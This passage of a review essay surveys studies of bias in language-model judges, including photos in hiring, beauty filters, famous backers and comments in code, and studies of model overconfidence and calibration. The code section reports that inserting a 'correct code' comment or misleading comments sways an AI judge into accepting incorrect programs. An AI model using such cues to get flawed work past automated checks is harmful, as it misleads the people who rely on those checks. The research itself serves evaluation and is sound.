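| GPT-4o-mini | +2.5 | +1.2 | +0.9 |
| LLaVA-OneVision 72B | +4.3 | +4.2 | +3.8 |
| InternVL2.5 26B | −0.7 | −0.6 | −0.7 |

LLaVA-OneVision's total scores rose by about four points whatever the picture showed, so most of the increase came from having a picture at all. If every applicant sends one, the ranking will hardly change, but if only some do, those applicants gain an advantage. GPT-4o's total scores depended on the setting, and an applicant pictured in an office scored two points more than the same applicant in a kitchen.

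Short silent videos of a man in an online interview had a similar effect on GPT-4o-mini. The total score it gave was 2.0 to 2.5 points higher than with the résumé alone, and the setting, whether an office, a café or a house, made little difference.

Kim and colleagues measured how far the model's written explanation in each reply strayed from the résumé, and they counted such a shift as halo only if this straying could statistically account for all of it. This rule counts GPT-4o's 1.9-point shift for the office picture as halo, but not GPT-4o-mini's 2.5-point shift. Some of the shifts it excludes may be chance. But the rule is too strict for the definition used here, because an applicant benefits from the picture whether or not the model's explanation draws on it. The rule also assumes that the explanation shows what moved the score, and Nisbett and Wilson's students were wrong about what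 had moved their own scores.

The hobbies affected the ratings for education less than those for experience and communication. A résumé states an applicant's education but contains little about how well she communicates, so much of the effect may be the weak form of halo, in which an impression fills a gap in the information.

Kim and colleagues designed the pictures to imply no job skills. But some of those that raised GPT-4o's total most showed the applicant giving a presentation or working at a whiteboard, which is at least weak evidence that she does these things. The 1.8 points GPT-4o added for a picture of her standing in a lobby are harder to justify. Nothing justifies the gap in ratings from a smaller model, LLaVA-OneVision 7B, which rated white men at least 0.4 points higher on average than any other group.

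### Attractive faces

*Beauty and the Bias* (Gulati, D'Incà and colleagues, 2025) tests the effect of looks directly, using photographs of 462 people in identical clothes with neutral expressions and a second version of each photograph made with a popular selfie app's beauty filter. At least 25 people had rated each picture. The average attractiveness rating was higher with the filter for 96.1% of the faces and lower for none.

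Gulati and colleagues then showed seven open models, with between 4 and 13 billion parameters, one picture at a time and had them choose between two words, such as "confident" and "insecure". They asked each question in four orders, because models often favour whichever option comes first. In 33 of the questions, one word was a good trait and the other a bad one. Depending on the model, the filter made a statistically significant difference in 28 to 33 of these. It shifted answers towards the good trait in all but three questions for DeepSeek's model and one for Qwen2.

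These counts show how consistent the effect is but not how large, since with 924 pictures even a small shift can be statistically significant. The models also saw only a face and could not decline to answer. A model judging a résumé or an essay has much better evidence, so we can infer little from these results about how far looks would move its scores. Gulati and colleagues left out closed models such as GPT-4 because the owners of the photographs forbid sending the images to companies' servers.

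One comparison suggests that the models did not use looks selectively. Gulati and colleagues included eight pairs of jobs, such as model and make-up artist, in which looks matter for one of the two. The filter made a significant difference in 91.1% of these on average, compared with 92.6% of the questions about good and bad traits.

A beauty filter cannot make the person in the photograph more confident, so the cue was uninformative in this experiment. But the models had no information about the filter. Attractive people may in fact be more confident on average, perhaps because others treat them better. If so, someone guessing from a face alone would be right to consider looks, and their ratings would shift in the same direction as the models' did. This defence works less well for some of the other traits, such as trustworthiness. Still, a cue that is uninformative in an experiment can be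 useful evidence in the world the rater learned from.

### When a cue is evidence

The same problem is more serious in an experiment by Camuffo, Gambardella and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research*. In August 2025 they repeatedly asked which of the same two business models was more likely to succeed from an investor's viewpoint, an online shop for eco-friendly children's clothes or a business selling sustainable clothing to young adults. They added to the prompt that Peter Thiel, Elon Musk or Saeid Kazemi "backs this model". Thiel and Musk are famous technology investors and founders, while Kazemi co-wrote the paper.

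Camuffo and colleagues collected 20 answers with each name. The probability of choosing a given business differed by 12.7 percentage points between Thiel and Kazemi and by 13.2 between Musk and Kazemi, but by only 0.6 between Thiel and Musk. They conclude that prestige contaminates the model's judgement.

The difference is probably not random variation. In a separate test, GPT-4o answered an identical prompt 100 times, and its probability of choosing the children's shop varied between .68 and .92. Single answers vary widely, but averages of 20 answers should usually vary by only about .01 or .02.

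Fame is still only one possible explanation. Moving a clause within the question without changing its meaning shifted the choice by 8 to 28 points relative to other wordings, so changing the name might have an effect this large even if fame played no role. Kazemi's name is also Iranian, unlike the other two. Without a result for a prompt that names nobody, it is impossible to tell whether the famous names helped or the unknown one hurt. Testing several famous and several unknown names on many pairs of businesses would address most of these objections.

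Suppose fame is the cause. Would it be an error? Investors such as Thiel choose businesses for a living, so their choices may be evidence. Bayes' rule gives the size of the shift that a rational judge would make. If the backer picks the better of two businesses with probability *q*, then:

odds after hearing of the backing = odds before × *q* / (1 − *q*)

Take a judge that starts out undecided, at 50%. A rise of 13 points, to 63%, is rational if the backer picks the better business 63% of the time. For a judge that starts at 80%, which is closer to GPT-4o's usual answer, the same rise requires a backer who is right 77% of the time. That would be an impressive record, especially for two technology investors choosing between clothing shops. (The calculation treats the probability of the model's answer as its degree of belief. A judge that simply named the likelier winner would give the same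 answer every time.)

Even if a rich investor chose a business at random, the money and publicity he brings would make it more likely to succeed. The question was about success, so a judge should take his backing into account.

However, the added sentence did not specify which of the two businesses the investor backed. A reader who cannot tell has no reason to change their judgment about which will do better. The language model may have taken "this model" to mean the business model it had just read about, but the experiment was not designed to test this.

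A better test would ask about something that backing cannot affect, such as how well the description of a business model is written. In another part of the study, Camuffo and colleagues asked which business model was better written, and the answers differed by 12 to 13 points from those about success. If Thiel's name also shifted the answers about writing, that shift would be much harder to call rational.

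How much of the work the judge can see also matters. An investor may know things about a business that a short description leaves out, so his opinion gives the judge new information. A teacher who has read the whole essay learns much less from hearing that the student goes to a good school. If the judge could assess the work perfectly, the cue would add nothing, and any change it caused in the rating would be an error. Real judges make mistakes, so giving an informative cue some weight can make their ratings more accurate, as in the earlier example with argument and grammar.

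### Comments and names in computer code

Code is a useful test case because the judge sees the whole program, and running it shows whether it works. For *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover*, Moon, Hwang and colleagues (2026) took solutions that people had submitted to a programming contest. They used 200 correct and 200 incorrect solutions in each of five languages and removed all the comments. They then made six changes that leave a program's behaviour the same:

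- a comment that reads "correct code"
- a comment that an expert wrote the program
- a comment that a beginner wrote it
- two or three comments that misdescribe what it does
- strings of 24 random letters in place of the variable names
- an extra function that the program never uses

Eight models judged whether each program did what the task required, after reasoning step by step. These are GPT-4o's results for Python, in per cent, with the average of the two columns added:

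| Change | Correct programs accepted | Incorrect programs rejected | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.7 | 63.1 | 73.9 |
| "Correct code" | 92.2 | 51.0 | 71.6 |
| Expert author | 84.6 | 60.8 | 72.7 |
| Beginner author | 79.6 | 71.0 | 75.3 |
| Misleading comments | 60.5 | 82.5 | 71.5 |
| Random names | 87.3 | 55.4 | 71.4 |
| Unused function | 77.7 | 67.2 | 72.5 |

Most of the changes made the judge more lenient or more severe without making it much less accurate overall. With "correct code" at the top, GPT-4o accepted more of the correct programs and also more of the incorrect ones. The beginner's comment had the opposite effect and slightly raised average accuracy. A developer who looked only at overall accuracy could miss these shifts. But a programmer who wanted to get bad code past the judge could improve their chances by adding one line, which raised the share of incorrect programs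 accepted from 36.9% to 49.0%.

The claim of expertise is the closest of these cues to prestige, and it had surprisingly little effect. In the four languages with full GPT-4o results at hand, it never changed acceptance by more than 4.3 points. Each figure is based on 200 programs, so many of the smaller shifts could be chance. Moon and colleagues cite earlier research in which fabricated references swayed judges of ordinary prose, so the weak effect here may not apply to other kinds of work. An expert's code is more often right, which might justify a small shift, but anyone can add a comment claiming expertise.

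The misleading comments had the largest effect. GPT-4o accepted 86.5% of the correct Java programs without them and 59.8% with them, a drop of 26.7 points. This is a serious problem for anyone who relies on such a judge, but it is hardly a halo effect. The judge gave too much weight to false statements about what it had to assess, rather than being influenced by a good or bad impression of something else.

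The other two changes are better candidates for halo. Random variable names make a program harder to read, yet they made GPT-4o more likely to accept incorrect programs in all four languages. Moon and colleagues suggest that strange names may look sophisticated. The bias appeared even when names were only slightly longer than the originals, and it grew with length. The unused function made GPT-4o reject more correct Python programs, but it made Gemini 2.0 Flash accept more of both correct and incorrect programs. Asking the judges to write test cases before giving a verdict did not remove the biases.

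The models used as judges in the hiring, face and code experiments came out between 2023 and early 2025, and developers have released several generations since. Companies can run the open models, such as Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5, on their own computers indefinitely, so those models' faults may still affect ratings after better models are available. Access to closed models, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, depends on their developers. The direction of an effect often differed even between models of the same family and date, so these results are a poor basis for predicting how a newer judge will respond to a photograph or a comment.

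### Edits that should change the verdict

A judge that gives everything the same score passes every test described so far, because no photograph, name or comment changes its scores. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) therefore argue in *A Judge Should Know What Changed* that a valid judge's verdict should change after an edit that matters to the criterion and stay the same after one that doesn't.

Chen and colleagues measure *S*, the share of harmless edits that leave a judge's verdict unchanged, and *R*, the share of meaningful edits that change it. A judge that always gives the same verdict has an *S* of 1 and an *R* of 0, while one that changes its verdict after every edit has an *S* of 0 and an *R* of 1. They prove that neither number limits the other, so ignoring every irrelevant cue is no evidence that a judge responds to relevant ones.

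Whether an edit should change a rating depends on the criterion. Making a text more formal should affect a rating of its tone, but not a rating of whether its claims are justified. Random variable names make a program much harder to read but don't affect whether it works. The size of an edit doesn't show whether it should change the rating, because changing two words can alter what a claim means, while rewriting a paragraph can preserve its meaning.

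Chen and colleagues tested how well seven judges could tell whether scientific claims went further than the evidence. If the original claim was that a method "may improve performance in this basin", an edit might widen its scope to all basins, or strengthen it to "substantially and consistently improves performance". Human annotators decided whether each edit ought to change the verdict. The judges gave graded scores, which Chen and colleagues converted to verdicts using their own cut-offs, set so that at least 90% of harmless edits left the verdict unchanged. At those cut-offs, *S* was .945 and *R* was .319, so the judges missed about two thirds of the edits that should have mattered. All seven were better at catching wider scope than greater strength, by an average of 12 percentage points.

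*R* is low partly because the edits were deliberately small, so a judge's score can move in the right direction without crossing the cut-off. A cut-off that keeps harmless edits from changing the verdict will also keep some meaningful edits from changing it. The judges were still nearly six times as likely to change their verdict after a meaningful edit as after a harmless one. The result covers only one criterion, and a subtle one.

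Moon and colleagues' data allow a rough version of the same check because they include incorrect programs. With no added comments, GPT-4o accepted 84.7% of correct Python programs and 36.9% of incorrect ones, a gap of 48 points. The words "correct code" raised acceptance of incorrect programs by 12 points, a quarter of that gap, and the misleading comments lowered acceptance of correct programs by 24 points, half of the gap.

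The hiring experiment used résumés at two levels of quality, so it could provide a similar yardstick. If the better résumé raises a model's total by only four points, an office photograph worth two points is a serious problem. If it raises the total by thirty, the photograph will only affect the ranking of applicants who were already nearly level.

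## Overconfidence in single answers and verdicts

A school may still be able to use a model judge that makes mistakes if the judge's confidence shows which scores a teacher should check. The confidence has to match how often the judge is right (calibration) and be higher for right answers than for wrong ones (discrimination), and a model can have either property without the other.

### Four measures

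Suppose a model answers ten questions. It states 90% confidence in five answers, of which three are right, and 60% in the other five, of which four are right. Its average confidence is .75 and its accuracy is .70, so:

overconfidence = .75 − .70 = .05

On its own, this figure makes the model look nearly perfect because the model's errors mostly cancelled out. Its confidence was 30 points too high for the first five answers and 20 points too low for the others.

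Expected calibration error (ECE) avoids the cancelling by ignoring the direction of each error. The researcher sorts the answers into bins by confidence, finds the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its share of the answers:

ECE = sum over bins of (share of answers) × |confidence − accuracy| = .5 × .30 + .5 × .20 = .25

ECE doesn't show whether confidence was too high or too low, and its value depends on how the bins are chosen. With a single bin from 50% to 100%, this model's ECE would be only .05. Small samples also inflate ECE, because even a perfectly calibrated model cannot get exactly 90% of five answers right.

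The Brier score, which comes from weather forecasting, needs no bins. It counts a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0:

Brier score = average of (confidence − outcome)²

In the example, a right answer adds .01 at 90% confidence and .16 at 60%, while a wrong answer adds .81 at 90% and .36 at 60%. The total is 3 × .01 + 2 × .81 + 4 × .16 + 1 × .36 = 2.65, and dividing by ten gives a Brier score of .265. Lower is better, and the model would have scored .25 by stating 50% every time. Reporting confidence honestly gives the best expected score. A model with a 70% chance of being right can expect .21 if it states 70% and .25 if it states 90%. But the Brier score also improves when a model gets more answers right, so a good score does not prove good calibration.

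AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures discrimination alone. It is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. The example has 7 × 3 = 21 such pairs. The right answer has higher confidence in 3 pairs, equal confidence in 10 and lower confidence in 8, so AUROC is (3 + 5) / 21, or .38. A value of 1 means that every right answer ranks above every wrong one, and random confidence values would average .5. In this example, a teacher who checked the five answers with the lowest confidence would find only one of the three mistakes.

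Here is the same model next to two others that also get seven of ten answers right:

| Stated confidence | Overconfidence | ECE | Brier | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% and 60%, as in the example | .05 | .25 | .265 | .38 |
| 70% for every answer | 0 | 0 | .21 | .50 |
| 99% when right, 98% when wrong | .29 | .29 | .29 | 1 |

A model that gives 70% confidence to every answer and gets 70% of them right is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help a teacher decide which answers to check. A teacher could find every mistake made by a badly overconfident model that gives 99% to its right answers and 98% to its wrong ones, provided the teacher knew this pattern.

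### Eleven models on six sets of questions

Moore, who with Healy distinguished the three meanings of overconfidence, has since helped to test language models for it. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, put six sets of questions to 11 models released in 2024 and 2025, and preregistered their plans. On most of the sets, each model wrote out some brief reasoning, then answered and stated how likely it was to be right. Across all the questions, average confidence was 88% and accuracy 79%, an overconfidence of 9 points. (Weighting their published results by the number of questions in each set gives 81% and 72%, which is the same gap.)

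The gap varied greatly between sets. These are averages over the 11 models, in per cent:

| Questions | Accuracy | Confidence | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science, multiple choice (SciQ) | 96.2 | 91.0 | −5.2 |
| Reading passages (SAT) | 94.4 | 82.0 | −12.4 |
| True-or-false trivia (BoolQ) | 82.0 | 92.5 | +10.5 |
| Logic puzzles (LSAT) | 58.6 | 84.0 | +25.5 |
| Guessing lifespans (LifeEval) | 53.4 | 60.6 | +7.2 |
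| Checking supplied answers (HaluEval) | 52.1 | 68.9 | +16.8 |

Models were underconfident on the two easiest sets and overconfident on the rest. Psychologists call this the hard-easy effect, and Lichtenstein and Fischhoff found it in people in the 1970s. *Confidence biases and learning among intuitive Bayesians* (2017) reports it across three levels of a single task. People underestimated their success at the easy first level, where 87% succeeded, and overestimated it at both harder levels.

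The average for the logic puzzles combines two very different groups of models. Four models, DeepSeek-R1, o3 and two versions of Gemini 2.5, got 95% to 97% right. The other seven got 29% to 45% right and were 64% to 90% confident. Nearly all the overconfidence came from these seven, while o3 was underconfident by 15 points. Because the same puzzles were easy for some models and hard for others, a benchmark's reputation for difficulty is a poor guide to whether a particular model will be overconfident or underconfident on it. The set was small, at 86 questions, because Michael and colleagues kept only those that every model had answered in a usable form.

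Question difficulty does not fully explain the overconfidence either. Models answered 82% of the trivia questions correctly but were still overconfident by more than 10 percentage points, whereas people tend to become underconfident at about that accuracy.

### Changing only the difficulty

Logic puzzles differ from science questions in much more than difficulty. To vary difficulty alone, Michael and colleagues built LifeEval. A typical question says that an American man has lived to at least 25, asks at what age he will die, and asks how likely the guess is to be within 5 years of the truth. The other versions ask about 1, 10 or 20 years and change the person's sex or age. Official US life tables then give the real probability that the guess is close enough:

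probability = sum, over each age within the range, of (chance of living to that age) × (chance of dying at that age)

Most tests can only compare confidence with whether an answer turned out right. LifeEval compares it with a known probability, so luck in individual outcomes doesn't affect the result. The question's difficulty is also clear from the prompt, since guessing to within a year is harder than guessing to within 20.

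Models did not adjust nearly enough. At 1 year, they stated 34.2% on average when the real probability was 9.6%. At 20 years, they stated 80.5% when it was 92.0%. Their guesses were good. The best possible guesses would have been close enough 56.8% of the time, and all but the smallest model managed 53% to 55%. What varied was the confidence:

| | Close enough | Confidence | ECE | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
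| Five reasoning models | 54.2% | 53.5% | .037 | .17 |
| Six chat models | 52.8% | 66.5% | .150 | .73 |

The slope measures how much overconfidence rises as questions get harder. It would be 0 if confidence tracked difficulty perfectly and about 1 if confidence never changed. Claude Haiku 3's slope was .996, and its average confidence of 80% barely changed as the questions got harder. The slope was .05 for DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, meaning one trained to work through a problem at length before answering.

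Two things complicate the advantage of reasoning models. First, Michael and colleagues sorted the models by how their developers market them, which is only a rough guide to how they worked in the experiment. Gemini 2.5 Flash counted as a chat model but solved 97% of the logic puzzles, while Claude Sonnet 4 counted as a reasoning model and solved 45%. Second, some models seem to have memorized the life tables, which would let them recall the right confidence instead of estimating it. Claude Sonnet 4, as a judge, found strong evidence of memorization in 71% of the answers from DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro and in half of those from o3.

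The hard-easy effect remains after leaving out every answer with any sign of such knowledge, but this leaves only 35 to 45 answers from each of those three models, too few to show much about them. Claude Sonnet 3.7 provides better evidence because it showed almost no sign of using the tables. Its slope was .18 on the remaining questions, compared with .60 for GPT-4o, a chat model that also showed no strong sign of using them.

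Difficulty is less obvious in most questions than in LifeEval's, and a model's own sense of it can be misleading. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026) had models rate the difficulty of problems from a graduate economics exam. Adding a misleading detail to the problems reduced accuracy most on those the models had rated easy. This may be partly because a model can't do worse on a problem it already fails. Still, the result suggests that rating a problem easy is no sign that a model will answer it correctly despite a misleading detail.

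### Noise or bias?

The hard-easy effect can arise without any tendency to overrate oneself. Michael and colleagues favour an explanation that Erev, Wallsten and Budescu proposed in 1994 for the effect in people, in which confidence is merely a noisy signal of accuracy. Harder questions lower accuracy directly, but they lower confidence only to the extent that the model detects the difficulty.

The arithmetic is the same as in Moore and Healy's quiz. Suppose a model usually gets 70% of questions right, and its confidence falls halfway between 70% and its real chance on the questions in front of it. Over its usual mix of questions, it is not overconfident on average. On a set where it gets 40% right, it will state 55% on average and look 15 points overconfident. On a set where it gets 95% right, it will state 82.5% on average and look 12.5 points underconfident.

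If that is the full explanation, the 9-point average in Michael and colleagues' study partly reflects which questions they chose. They acknowledge this but think the explanation is incomplete, because a model can also lack relevant knowledge without any sign that the knowledge is missing.

Three comparisons would help to separate noise from bias. One is average confidence. Noise pulls confidence towards the middle but does not change the average, as long as the questions are a fair sample of what the model is usually asked. On LifeEval, reasoning models fit this pattern. Their confidence was slightly too insensitive to difficulty, but its average was within a point of the truth. Chat models' confidence was nearly 14 points too high on average, which noise alone would not produce on a fair sample. This is not decisive, though, because nobody knows what a fair sample is for a chatbot, and the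 researchers chose LifeEval's ranges.

Researchers can also help distinguish noise from a general tendency to overstate confidence by grouping the same answers in two ways, first by stated confidence and then by question difficulty. Noise makes the highest confidence look too high in the first grouping and makes confidence on the easiest questions look too low in the second. A general tendency to overstate would raise confidence in both.

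The most direct test for random noise is to ask a model for its confidence many times, in new conversations and different words, and average the replies. Averaging would shrink the noise, and any remaining error would be stable. Michael and colleagues ran all but one of the models at a setting that minimises random variation, so the insensitivity they found probably doesn't come from random noise. Claude Haiku 3 is the clearest example, because a model that states 80% every time has no noise and still shows the strongest possible hard-easy effect.

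Which explanation is correct matters less to a school deciding which scores to check, because a stated confidence of 34% will mislead a teacher equally in either case if the true figure is 10%. It matters more for predicting a model's confidence on new questions, because a model with a general bias will be overconfident on easy ones too.

### Newer models

The best models released since then are no longer clearly overconfident. ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Bench*, tested 15 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in a study published in July. They wrote 200 multiple-choice questions, each with four options, and kept them private so that no model could have seen them in training. There are 50 of each kind:

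- spatial puzzles, such as where a marble ends up when someone turns over a mug with a hole in it
- calculations in which one rounding slip gives a plausible wrong answer
- the exact word at some position in a famous book
- facts that a model has no way of knowing, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day

Each model answered everything three times. Someone who guesses at random and states 25% gets a Brier score of .1875, and five of the 15 models did worse than that. This is a lenient standard for an accurate model, though. A model that is right 83% of the time can get .14 by stating 83% for every answer, without any idea which ones are wrong. The last column below gives this figure for each model, calculated from its accuracy:

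| | Accuracy | ECE | Brier | Brier if it always stated its accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | .069 | .103 | .182 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 82.7% | .086 | .103 | .143 |
| One human | 70.5% | .053 | .105 | .208 |
| GPT-5 Standard | 76.6% | .067 | .117 | .179 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 69.0% | .096 | .145 | .214 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.4% | .198 | .213 | .212 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 57.8% | .169 | .251 | .244 |
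| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.3% | .344 | .367 | .247 |

Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro have the same Brier score, but accuracy contributes more to Gemini's score, while Opus's depends more on assigning lower confidence to answers that are likely to be wrong. Gemini 2.5 Pro's confidence ratings were uninformative by this measure. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite would have scored much better by stating 55% every time. It was among the newest models in the study, so newer models are not necessarily well calibrated.

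The human was a single volunteer with internet access and one minute per question. The volunteer's confidence added more than any model's in the table, but one person is a weak basis for comparison.

Claude Opus 4.6 was underconfident on all four kinds of question. On the unknowable ones, the best models tended to state 25% confidence but were right more often than that. ffrench-Constant and colleagues regard underconfidence as the safer error, which is true for most uses. The models' higher accuracy may also mean that some of the options were easier to guess than intended. Flash-Lite stated confidence either near 25% or above 80% for nearly all its answers, and was severely overconfident about the puzzles and the words from books.

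*An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (Meyer, Rossi and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Sonnet 5 and DeepSeek Flash in September on 99 trivia questions. The models answered 92% and 91% correctly, with an ECE of .048 and .029. Their reported confidence distinguished right answers from wrong ones very well, with an AUROC of .94 and .96. But the models made only eight and nine mistakes, and the questions were ordinary trivia, so the results are weak evidence about hard problems.

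Meyer and colleagues also found that errors in the answer key can make a model look more overconfident than it is. For example, one answer was marked wrong because the model wrote "Hazell" where the key had "James Hazell". A model that was 95% sure of that answer would look overconfident even though it was right. The two models scored 88% and 86% with automatic marking, and correcting the marks by hand raised both scores by several points. The researchers rechecked only the answers marked wrong, so they would have missed any wrong answers marked right. An error of that size matters little for a model that is overconfident by 25 points, but it could account for most of a five-point gap.

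A model can also signal doubt by declining to answer. In its September 2026 system card for Mythos 5.1, a report on the model's abilities and risks, Anthropic says that when answering factual questions without access to sources, the model abstains less often than Mythos 5 and gives both more right and more wrong answers. The score that combines the two was about the same. The newer model may be more confident, or it may only be answering at confidence levels where the older one would have abstained.

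### Answers near the ceiling

Some models state nearly the same high confidence whatever the question. In *Verbal Confidence Saturation in 3–9B Open-Weight Instruction-Tuned LLMs*, Cacioli (2026) asked seven small models, with 3 to 9 billion parameters, 524 trivia questions and had them rate their confidence from 0 to 100. On average, they stated 95% or more for 91.7% of their answers, although they got only 59% to 76% right. Two of them never stated less than 50% in more than 500 answers. AUROC, which measures how well stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones, ranged from .53 to .68, where .5 is chance.

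Ordinary overconfidence is easy to correct. If the answers a model gives with 90% confidence are right 70% of the time, a developer can replace every 90% with 70%. But if 97% of a model's answers have the same confidence, they will still have the same confidence as each other after the correction. The average would be right, but a teacher still couldn't tell which of those answers to check. For this reason, Cacioli treats such confidence as unusable rather than badly calibrated.

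The models seem to contain some of the missing information. Their average confidence was lower on questions that more of them got wrong, with a correlation of .50 between difficulty and confidence. Individual models' stated confidence showed little of this pattern. Cacioli also tried a second prompt, which offered ten classes from "No chance" to "Almost certain", but it reduced accuracy to below 5% for five of the seven models. Both prompts were short, and Cacioli always took the model's most probable output, so a different way of asking might recover more information.

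Larger models can have a similar problem, depending on the question. In *Before You Interpret the Profile* (2026), Cacioli borrows a precaution from personality testing, where testers check whether people answered meaningfully before interpreting their scores. Twenty models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, worked through 524 tasks. After most answers, they chose whether to keep or withdraw the answer and whether to bet that it was right. In 16 models, keeping an answer correlated only weakly with its being right (.18 on average). Cacioli classified the other four as invalid, meaning that their choices should not be interpreted. These included a version of Qwen that kept 97% of its wrong answers and Gemini 3.1 Pro, whose correlation was zero.

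Yet Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 tied for first place on ConfidenceBench, even though Claude kept 88% of its wrong answers in this keep-or-withdraw test. The results may be compatible, because a model can sensibly keep both an answer it is 60% sure of and one it is 99% sure of, and its choice to keep them doesn't show the difference. The two tests also used different tasks. A model that fails one may therefore still pass the other, so developers need to test confidence in the form they intend to use.

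DeepSeek-R1, the strangest of the four models, withdrew 95% of its right answers and only about 8% of its wrong ones, while betting on nearly every answer. Its correlation of −.80 is the strongest in the study, and anyone who knew about it could predict the model's mistakes very well by reversing its choices. The model may have misread the instruction. Cacioli describes this pattern as inverted monitoring and Gemini 3.1 Pro's as uninformative responding, although both models count as invalid.

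### Confidence in verdicts

A judge's verdict is also an answer, so the same measures apply to it. In the HaluEval part of their study, Michael and colleagues gave the models a short passage, a question and a ready-made answer, and asked for the probability that the answer was correct. Of these answers, 52% were true and the rest were deliberately false, so a model that could not tell true answers from false ones should give a probability of about 52% each time.

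The models' average confidence was 69%. OpenAI's o3 came closest to the actual share of correct answers, with an average confidence of 54% and an expected calibration error (ECE) of .02. Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 96%, with an ECE of .45, and was close to useless for detecting false answers, although it was among the better-calibrated models on LifeEval. The prompt may have raised the models' confidence by telling them that the answers were their own. The models also gave their confidence ratings without first writing out any reasoning, unlike on the other sets.

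For judges choosing between two texts, the broadest test is Tian, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Overconfidence in LLM-as-a-Judge*. They used *JudgeBench* (2024), whose 350 pairs each contain one correct answer and one that is subtly wrong, and obtained the confidence of 14 judges in up to three ways. They asked for it, they gave the same prompt ten times and counted how often the judge repeated its most common verdict, and they read the token probability. Seven of the judges are below, with accuracy from the runs with stated confidence, and all figures in percentage points:

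| Judge | Accuracy | ECE, stated | ECE, repeated | ECE, token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 76.9 | 12.1 | 7.2 | 6.8 |
| o3-mini | 74.3 | 16.0 | 18.5 | |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 64.3 | 18.0 | 34.5 | |
| GPT-4.1 | 63.1 | 26.4 | 34.9 | 34.5 |
| GPT-4o | 49.7 | 39.3 | 47.1 | 45.1 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 42.0 | 47.4 | 54.3 | 53.5 |
| Mistral Nemo | 20.3 | 74.2 | 68.9 | 64.6 |

The judges varied enormously in accuracy but little in confidence. If nearly all the miscalibration was overconfidence, average stated confidence is roughly accuracy plus ECE, which is 82% for Claude Sonnet 4 and between 89% and 95% for the other six. The less accurate judges were worse calibrated mainly because they made more errors without being less confident.

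Repeating the prompt made most of these judges look even more certain. GPT-4o almost always gave the same verdict all ten times, but it was wrong about half the time. A judge can be consistent because it keeps making the same mistake. Meyer and colleagues saw this in newer models when they gave them three more attempts at each question. DeepSeek Flash repeated its original mistake in all three attempts for four of its nine errors, and Claude Sonnet 5 did so for two of its eight.

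The accuracies in the table look low, because choosing between two answers at random should give 50%. Judges often favour whichever answer comes first, so researchers usually show each pair in both orders. According to *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* (2025), it is standard to count a judge as right only if it picks the better answer both times. Guessing then gives 25%, and always choosing the first answer gives 0%. If Tian and colleagues followed this practice, it would explain the low figures.

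It would also exaggerate the overconfidence. A judge that is right 70% of the time in each order, independently, and reports 70% confidence is perfectly calibrated about each verdict. But it will be right in both orders only 49% of the time, so it will look 21 points overconfident. This could account for a good part of GPT-4o's 39 points, but not of Mistral Nemo's 74.

Changing the order also tests confidence without an answer key. *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores* (2026) had models decide which of two texts was more relevant to a search. Depending on the model, 24% to 45% of the verdicts reversed when the texts swapped places. In about three quarters of those cases, the model was more than 95% confident both times, even though it had chosen a different text. These confidence levels violate the laws of probability, because the probabilities of two mutually exclusive outcomes cannot add up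 to more than 1. Gigerenzer's objection that overconfidence breaks no law of probability therefore does not apply here.

Confidence also did not distinguish wrong verdicts from right ones. Excluding the reversals, one model, Gemma, had an average confidence of .979 when it was right and .964 when it was wrong. Confidence can still separate right verdicts from wrong ones when the averages are this close, as it does for the model that states 99% and 98%, but only if it varies very little within each group.

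Where both kinds of confidence are available for a verdict, asking for a number can work better than reading the token probability. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) compares them on 490 pairs of texts, A and B. The table shows how often A really was better:

| Range of the probability that A is better | Stated, average | A was better | Token, average | A was better |
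|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to .2 | .17 | .12 | .03 | .31 |
| .2 to .4 | .29 | .41 | .31 | .57 |
| .4 to .6 | .43 | .53 | .50 | .38 |
| .6 to .8 | .69 | .46 | .69 | .36 |
| .8 to 1 | .88 | .76 | .98 | .61 |

The average gap was .12 for stated probabilities and .27 for token probabilities. When the token probability was close to certainty, A was better only 61% of the time. Michael and colleagues likewise found that token probabilities tended to be higher than stated confidence and were usually somewhat worse calibrated. However, their models had already reasoned to an answer, which raises the token probability.

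The stated probabilities were useful only near the ends of the scale. When the judge gave A around a 69% chance of being better, A was better 46% of the time, less often than when the judge gave it a 43% chance. A developer could reasonably give more weight to verdicts above 80% or below 20%, but would have no reason to trust a 70% verdict more than a 50% one.

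## Overrating one's whole performance and one's rank

Before a school decides which of a model's 500 essay scores a teacher should check, it has to decide whether to use the model at all. It could ask the model how many of the 500 scores will match the panel's (its total), or how it ranks, for example whether it marks more accurately than the school's own teachers. A model can be well calibrated about single scores and still get its total or its rank wrong.

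Someone who is 80% sure of each of 20 answers should expect to get 16 right, because the expected total is the sum of the confidences. People's estimates of their totals do not always match this sum. In one of the experiments below, 110 people answered 22 two-option questions and gave every answer a confidence of at least 50%, so their confidences added up to at least 11 right answers. When the researchers then asked them to estimate how many they had got right, the average reply was 9.7.

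### Estimates before and after a test

*Quantifying uncert-AI-nty* (Cash, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 2025) compared chatbots with people on five tasks. The Carnegie Mellon psychologists collected the answers between November 2023 and March 2025, using the best free version each company offered at the time, so all the models are now several generations old.

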